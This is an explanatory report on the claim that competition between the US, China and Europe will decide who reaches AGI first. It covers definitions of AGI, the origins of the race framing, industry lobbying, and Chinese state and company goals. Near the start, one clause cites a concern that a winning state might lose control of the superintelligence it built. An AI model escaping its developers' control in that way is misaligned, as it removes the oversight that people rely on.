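# Will competition between the United States, China and Europe decide which country reaches AGI first?

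## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though there is no agreed test for it. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Politicians, executives and analysts often describe this work as a race between nations, with a finish line and a winner, which is called the race framing. On this view, government policy will help decide which country gets there first, because American controls on chip exports hold China back, regulation holds Europe back, and the United States would lose its lead if it were too cautious.

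Some versions of the claim hardly concern AGI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House declared the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest without building AGI. Other versions are mainly about the harm that restraint could do. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect several from American politicians in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

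In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to AGI and acquire it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation and describes a belief that raises the stakes of such a race, that the first country to develop AGI could dominate the world.

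Taken apart, the claim rests on five propositions, and evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. AGI is a point that people can recognise when someone reaches it. If competent judges look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI, nobody can say who came first.
2. Nations are the competitors, and not only companies. Evidence for this would be governments that make AGI a goal and then fund or direct the work. If they merely host companies that race one another, "America wins" means little more than that the winner has its head office there.
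3. National policies change who gets there first. This asks for more than an effect. A chip ban might delay Chinese developers by a year and leave the order of arrival as it was, if they would have come second anyway.
4. A lead lasts long enough to matter. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a leader reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it.
5. Being first brings a lasting advantage. The strongest version of this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

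The last two are easy to confuse. How long a lead lasts depends on how fast rivals copy or catch up, while its value depends on what the leader can do in the meantime. Even a six-month lead could be decisive if AGI let its owner disable a rival's defences, and a six-year lead could be worth little if customers cared mostly about price. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, cites an estimate by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that China was perhaps three to six months behind. Froman asks what could happen in that time to put the winner in a categorically different position.

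The claim that national competition will decide who reaches AGI first requires only the first three propositions to be true. The other two explain why it would matter who is first, and much of the policy advice depends on them. Someone who expects rivals to catch up within months, and nothing irreversible to happen before then, has little reason to give up safety testing to be first.

Critics of the race framing reject different parts of it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the race has no finish line and that AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last, and they doubt that a first mover could lock in its customers. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could give one state a decisive advantage. They object to racing for it because the other side might win, or the winner might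 lose control of what it had built.

### Why the definition matters

People who talk about AGI mean at least three different things by it, and each puts the finish line somewhere else.

One meaning of AGI is human-level performance across a wide range of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests AI with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though both are old models now.

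Other researchers set a looser standard and think that AI has already met it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made that case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. Johnson, who reported on their argument for the University of California, describes a ladder of evidence with three rungs. The first is conversation good enough to pass for a human's, the second is expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and the third is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the second rung. They considered this enough because nobody expects a person to be perfect or to master everything before crediting them with general intelligence. They think the debate often confuses AGI with superintelligence.

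Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived even earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "We got AGI when we started to have language." Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which learned by predicting the next word in a text, were general even though they were barely articulate. If Agüera y Arcas or Chen and colleagues are right, an American company has already won the race, by 2023 on his account or by early 2026 on theirs.

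Many researchers disagree. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that much of this case rests on benchmarks, which are standardised tests of specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail general intelligence. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not first need to learn from the whole internet.

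OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a similar definition to survey AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they do agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among the forecasters.

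If AGI is defined by the work it can do, the wording of the definition could change which country reaches it first, as well as when. A cost ceiling favors developers whose models are cheap to run over those whose models are more capable but expensive. The Institute's definition also excludes physical work, while OpenAI's does not. If factory work counts, robots matter, and Froman's figures show that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories.

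Froman uses a third meaning, AI that surpasses human cognitive power and improves itself. The relevant measure here is how much of AI research AI can take over. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks one milestone towards this, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts are some twenty years earlier than the expert panel's median for automating office work, but an automated coder is a narrower milestone, and the group expects AI that matches top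 experts at nearly everything to come later.

A winner in this third sense might also be hard to identify, because self-improving AI would do its most important work inside the company that built it, and that company would not have to release it. The choice of definition also affects how plausible the later propositions seem. AI that speeds up the development of its own successors could turn a small lead into a large one, so defining AGI this way already gives some reason to believe that leads last. Defining it as matching an educated adult on a battery of tests does not.

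Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much the answer to whether a system is AGI depends on the definition used. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on performance, but not under the three based on levels of capability, a psychological profile or efficiency in learning new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition without data on jobs replaced. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so another assessor might score some of these differently.

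Microsoft and OpenAI had to agree in a contract on how to tell when AGI had arrived, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse at that point. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. Under a 2023 agreement, according to press reports, AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

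A declaration of sorts came less than five months later, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal announcement, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as a sign that the term had become marketing. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a threshold.

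Astra's test results did not settle whether AGI had been reached. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the goal in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, adds that Astra could handle 12-hour tasks alone at a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks at 80%. It also notes that Chinese developers took no part in defining the term AGI. If American companies set the definition, a Chinese company could meet it without anyone in Washington or Beijing agreeing that it had.

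### Models, chips and companies

An AI model is a program that developers create largely by training. They feed it very large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from further training after the initial stage and from letting models use more computing power while they answer.

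A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date, so today's frontier model will eventually stop being one. Lawmakers sometimes prefer a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 sets one at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations (single arithmetic steps), as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. General-purpose AI is a wider category that covers models that can do many different tasks, whether or not they are near the frontier.

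Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, counts as two. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach California's threshold in about twelve days. At 40% of full speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve, they would take about a month. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra.

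Developers can keep a model's weights secret and sell access to it, or publish them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and which users can then run and modify without restriction. Capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model gains some of the other's capability at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two methods when it trained versions of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to imitate its own reasoning model, R1, so the resulting models drew on both American and Chinese work.

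The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. China's include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The best-known developer in the European Union is Mistral AI, in Paris. "Europe" may mean only the EU, or it may include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. DeepMind began as a British company in 2010 and has belonged to Google since 2014, so if it built AGI first, both Britain and the United States could claim the win.

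## Where did the idea of a national race to AGI come from, and who promotes it?

The idea of an AI race began as a worry about industry and military power, and AGI was added later. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for AI, available in English in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said it wanted to build a "first-mover advantage". It wanted China to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The Council admitted that China still lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. It justified the plan partly by saying that the major developed countries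 had already made AI a national strategy.

Americans noticed China's timetable for AI. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, predicted in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, surpass the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is much more than a weapon. But he wanted a national effort. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told Breaking Defense (2017) that Schmidt was "absolutely right" to call for an American plan to match China's, and compared the moment to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's threat, "We will bury you".

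In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to match it, according to a later report in the *New Yorker*. One of the officials came to think the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, also tells the story in its investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

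Schmidt and Work soon became chair and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up under a 2018 defence bill. Its members included Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, who ran the software company Oracle. In their letter introducing the commission's final report in 2021, Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", as quoted in The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI*. The commission told Congress that "we must win the AI competition", as The Washington Times (2021) reported, and asked for billions of dollars in federal spending. It wanted a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI budget and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. But Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commission thought the United States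 could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

The executive summary of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* describes the contest as "not like the space race to the moon", because AI is not a single breakthrough. Four years later, the White House's AI Action Plan made the opposite comparison, beginning an appeal to win with the words "Just like we won the space race".

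### How AGI became the finish line

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo writes that American policymakers worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general. This turned into a worry that China might reach AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages". According to Triolo, that concern motivated both the support for American companies pursuing AGI and the chip export controls of October 2022, which were meant to slow China down.

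According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would have lasting dominance. If all three beliefs are true, a lead of a few months could be enough to secure that dominance. But if AGI is decades away or arrives gradually, a country that falls behind has time to recover.

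President Biden's senior officials seem to have taken the idea of a race seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 article by Axios reporters who had spoken to the officials privately and wrote that every conversation came back to China. They had other concerns, such as misinformation and job losses, but the reporters said the officials' overriding aim was to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

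Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He called for the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

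Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a related proposal that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Allied democracies would scale up AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government.

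In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body, recommended that the United States set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Altman had said seven years earlier that China had such a project.

Companies have also cited competition with China when asking for more ordinary policies. In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House science office its suggestions for the coming AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the letter and found that every policy proposal invoked it. OpenAI wanted American AI "built on democratic principles" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI, which it said required faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

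The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". According to Arbel and Tokson, the plan called for cutting red tape, removing barriers to innovation and approving infrastructure faster, and it discouraged states from regulating AI. But several of Trump's advisers did not believe the race had the finish line that had worried Biden's officials. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sacks was describing a competition for market share rather than for AGI, though people call both a race.

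In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, revived the stronger version of the idea. In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years and said that the nations leading in AI would shape how far democratic values prevail. He wanted the government to speed up the building of power plants and data centres, keep its controls on chip exports, and avoid any policy that delayed American model releases "even by a month". He also wanted fewer restrictions on training data, and he defended distillation. Instead of delaying releases, he proposed that companies give the government copies of their models partway through training, so that its engineers could start fixing security flaws early.

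A month later the argument helped to defeat, at least for the moment, a call for restraint from within the industry. On 12 September 2026 Amodei said that developers should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but also feared losing America's edge over China. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, quotes a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry who called the proposed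 slowdown "fear-mongering" that would disrupt global governance of AI.

### The case for the framing

Supporters of the race framing can start from how useful AI is, without having to show that China has a secret AGI project. A tool that makes armies, companies and laboratories more effective gives its leading user an advantage in every field at once. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". China's government has also declared its intention to lead, with target dates, in a 2017 plan that covers national defence as well as industry. Amodei worries about what an authoritarian state would do with this power, and has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if others let it build powerful AI first.

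Zuckerberg argues that rivals copy innovations within months, but people always want the best model available, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" and a one-month delay can lose much of it. Arbel and Tokson agree that rivals copy quickly, but conclude that leads are hardly worth racing for. They disagree with him about what a country can do with two months. But Zuckerberg also writes that if American companies get more than a few months ahead, taking longer to reduce new risks might be safer.

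There is also a safety argument for racing. American rules bind only American developers. If Chinese developers carry on, a pause in the United States does not prevent dangerous AI and may only mean that a less trusted government gets it first. Trump said that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, openly accepted the trade-off, saying that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of the people using it. The safety argument holds only if Chinese developers will not slow down, whatever the United States does.

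Evidence of Chinese efforts to catch up gives the case some support. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes an April House committee hearing on China's alleged campaign to steal America's AI edge, where the chairman called the smuggling of advanced chips a "pervasive threat". Smuggling shows that buyers in China badly want the chips, but not that they want them for AGI, because a company that wanted to sell a better chatbot would need them too.

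Some people who believe in the race see it as a problem. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Ferguson (2026) considers both dangerous and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Trump and Zuckerberg, by contrast, use the race as a reason to go faster.

### Who has used the argument, and for what

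Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation years before ChatGPT. Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2020 Will Hurd, then a Republican congressman, said he did not think breaking up the largest technology companies was how "we're going to out-compete China" (Vanian, 2020).

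*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites a 2018 warning by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that talk of a race carried its own risks, apart from those of an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote *When the chips are down* (April 2026) with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how technology companies used the race with China to lobby for a wide range of policies. Lu's article for Transformer presents much of the same research, so the two should count as one investigation.

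Much of the evidence about who promotes the idea of a race concerns state laws. In 2024 California considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, the head of a technology trade body called it "important in the race against China", according to Arbel and Tokson. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. Its aims include opposing policies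 that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Companies that sell to the government have also used the idea of a race to seek more funding. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Both companies pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won contracts, worth $249 million to Scale AI in 2022 and up to $10 billion to Palantir. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support.

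This evidence establishes that companies repeated the argument for years, paid others to repeat it, and asked for things that would profit them. It is weaker evidence that their efforts caused US policy, because Schmidt and Work were reacting to a real Chinese document, and some of the people who shaped Biden's chip controls came from research organisations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with its own views on AI that is now called Coefficient Giving, funded two of the groups that Transformer says influenced the administration, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder.

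Politicians in both parties use the framing, and not always to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led Washington to sacrifice rules at home, but it also cites Biden's farewell address, in which he called for safeguards on AI and insisted that America, not China, must lead. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China, and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

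People use the idea of a race with China to support opposing policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports an event at which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export control but wanted to sell others, so that more of the world would build on American technology. Nvidia went further and called the controls "misguided", saying that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. All three companies want America to win, and the two chipmakers favour a policy that lets them sell more chips. The race is also used to argue against regulation, on the grounds that it would help China win. One speaker in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI gave a different reason,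 cautioning against adopting the rules "that China has put in place", according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

These interests don't make the race framing false. Nvidia's profits have no effect on how close China is to AGI, and Aschenbrenner could be right about the free world's survival even though his fund benefits when people believe him. But an interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially when the speaker's word is the only evidence for it. Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese Manhattan Project rested on his word, while anyone can read China's 2017 plan. Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Amodei's call to slow an industry in which his company was a leader. Sacks was not impressed by that call and told the executives that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build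 it.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the premise that nations are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. His strongest objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He argues that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes this argument at length. Whether he is right depends on what China's government is doing, which evidence about American lobbying cannot settle.

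He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. Arbel and Tokson explain that each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which the other then takes as proof that it was right to worry. A small example comes from an AI conference in Shanghai that was under way when the White House released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. If China does now speed up, supporters of the framing will say that they saw it coming, critics will say that American policy helped to cause it, and both could be right.

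## Are the three governments trying to reach AGI first, or is the race between companies?

Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that nations are not really racing. Whether that is true depends on what their governments have set out to do and what they have funded. The Chinese, American and European authorities all say they want to lead in AI, but they mean different things by it, and their companies often have other goals.

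### What China's government has asked for

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", sets targets for how widely people use AI but none for how capable Chinese models should become. The State Council issued it in August 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English version, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The Council wants smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, city planning and bidding for public contracts, and it promises support for new model designs and very large computing clusters. A companion policy for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose large models in that sector.

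The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, sets priorities up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan covers AGI in half a sentence, where the government promises to encourage innovation in agents, robots and other areas "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*).

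Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. Kendra Schaefer, who wrote it, thinks the plan's use of the word "exploring" suggests that Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI. Officials may also not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The government's 2026 work report, which covers only that year, does not mention AGI.

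Readers disagree even about whether the half-sentence refers to AGI. Johanna Costigan, one of the editors of the DigiChina forum, translates the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI, meaning AI with many uses, which need not resemble a human mind. In an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant noted that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more, because it is usually tied to criteria for promotion. The wording alone is not enough to tell which meaning is intended, since ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report about DeepSeek, uses the same characters to explain the English letters "AGI".

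The Chinese plan's practical commitments are better evidence of the government's aims than its wording. American developers are trying to reach AGI with enormous clusters of chips, but the plan promises only feasibility studies for clusters of that kind. It also promises to make computing cheaper for small and medium-sized firms, which spreads scarce chips around instead of concentrating them. According to Trivium China, the government demands "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not in AI models.

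China still plans to compete. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", but Chorzempa finds military metaphors in it and talk of "fierce international competition". The Communist Party's earlier proposal for the plan, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, may explain how both can be right. The Party wanted to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, and a country can do well in that contest over factories and markets with models somewhat behind the best.

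At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for openness and spoke against rule by "one country" in AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping says 'one country' cannot monopolise AI* (2026). This is weak evidence about his intentions, because the leader of a country that is behind has good reason to oppose a monopoly whether or not he wants one for his own country.

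### What the state pays for

Chinese governments spend heavily on AI, mostly on incentives that make some business decisions cheaper than others. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, describes a proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when officials compare bids, and power subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres using Chinese chips. Companies respond to these incentives because it is profitable. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the proposal was final because public-sector customers already expected this. Sun concludes that the state "is not directing firms to build specific models".

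China's five-year plan gives companies the main role in deciding what research to do. Leading firms that take on national projects would have more freedom to choose their technical approach, pick their partners and distribute the money. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, reads this as an admission that too much Chinese research happens in universities and state institutes, far from the people who could sell the results.

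DeepSeek is the company to watch for signs of closer state involvement. In June 2026 it took outside investment for the first time, raising about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control by putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The state's semiconductor fund did not lead the round, although there had been speculation that it would. The national AI investment fund did take part, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

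DeepSeek raised more state money in a second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested in that round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes company records from November that list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, among the investors. These shareholdings give the state a closer view of DeepSeek and perhaps a way to influence it later, but they do not make it a government AGI project while Liang still runs the company.

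### What Chinese companies say they want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has been open about wanting AGI. A transcript of his 20 May meeting with potential investors leaked in July 2026, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine, according to Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026). Huxiu, the Chinese outlet that published the full text as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warned that software had transcribed the recording, AI had tidied the result, and nobody at the outlet had heard the original. But Jiang had already reported in June that Liang kept returning to AGI at an online meeting with investors in May.

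The transcript describes AGI as DeepSeek's only main line of work. According to ifeng's summary, Liang expects to get there in steps. Last year's step was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and this year's is agents. The next steps are continual learning, in which a model learns on the job as people do, then AI that improves itself and helps develop its successors, and finally robots. Liang also hopes to cut the American lead to six months or even three, with a fraction of the computing power.

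Liang certainly sees this as a race, but he isn't running it the way one would expect a national champion to. He says DeepSeek will publish its strongest models, and that history will abandon anyone who tries to keep AI's benefits to themselves. His priorities also differ from the government's. The five-year plan encourages AI-powered robots and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. Liang treats handling images and sound as a component and leaves robots until the end. If DeepSeek were carrying out a state plan for AGI, its research agenda would probably look more like the five-year plan.

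In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that achieving AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and that it was only the start of a path to superintelligence. He described three stages, ending with systems that improve themselves. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, called this the first time a major Chinese tech company had seriously promoted superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

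Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business. In the same speech, he described a 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) plan for AI infrastructure and predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would dominate the world, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). Alibaba's platform is a candidate to be one of them. Less than two months later, he described AGI as "a present reality", as Zhang (2025) reports in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. Either Wu had changed his definition of AGI or he uses the term loosely.

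Moonshot AI and Z.ai also have AGI in their stated missions. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 to build models that would lead to AGI, and one of his milestones was a system that keeps improving without human input. Z.ai describes itself as a laboratory dedicated to AGI that benefits humanity. These statements are easy to write, but the same is true of American companies' AGI missions, so it would be inconsistent to treat OpenAI's charter as proof of a race and ignore Z.ai's mission statement.

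### Is Beijing racing quietly?

Many analysts conclude that China's government prioritises deploying AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as competing over efficiency, adoption and AI in physical products, and treats Liang and Wu as exceptions because they talk about AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating national race "powerful, yet misleading" and says American companies are the ones racing. Eric Schmidt, who warned in 2017 that China would soon dominate AI, now argues with Selina Xu, a researcher on Chinese technology, that AGI is distracting American firms while China works on near-term uses. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* summarises their argument but warns that surveys disagree about whether China is ahead in adoption. Beijing's focus on deployment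 may therefore not have given China a lead in it.

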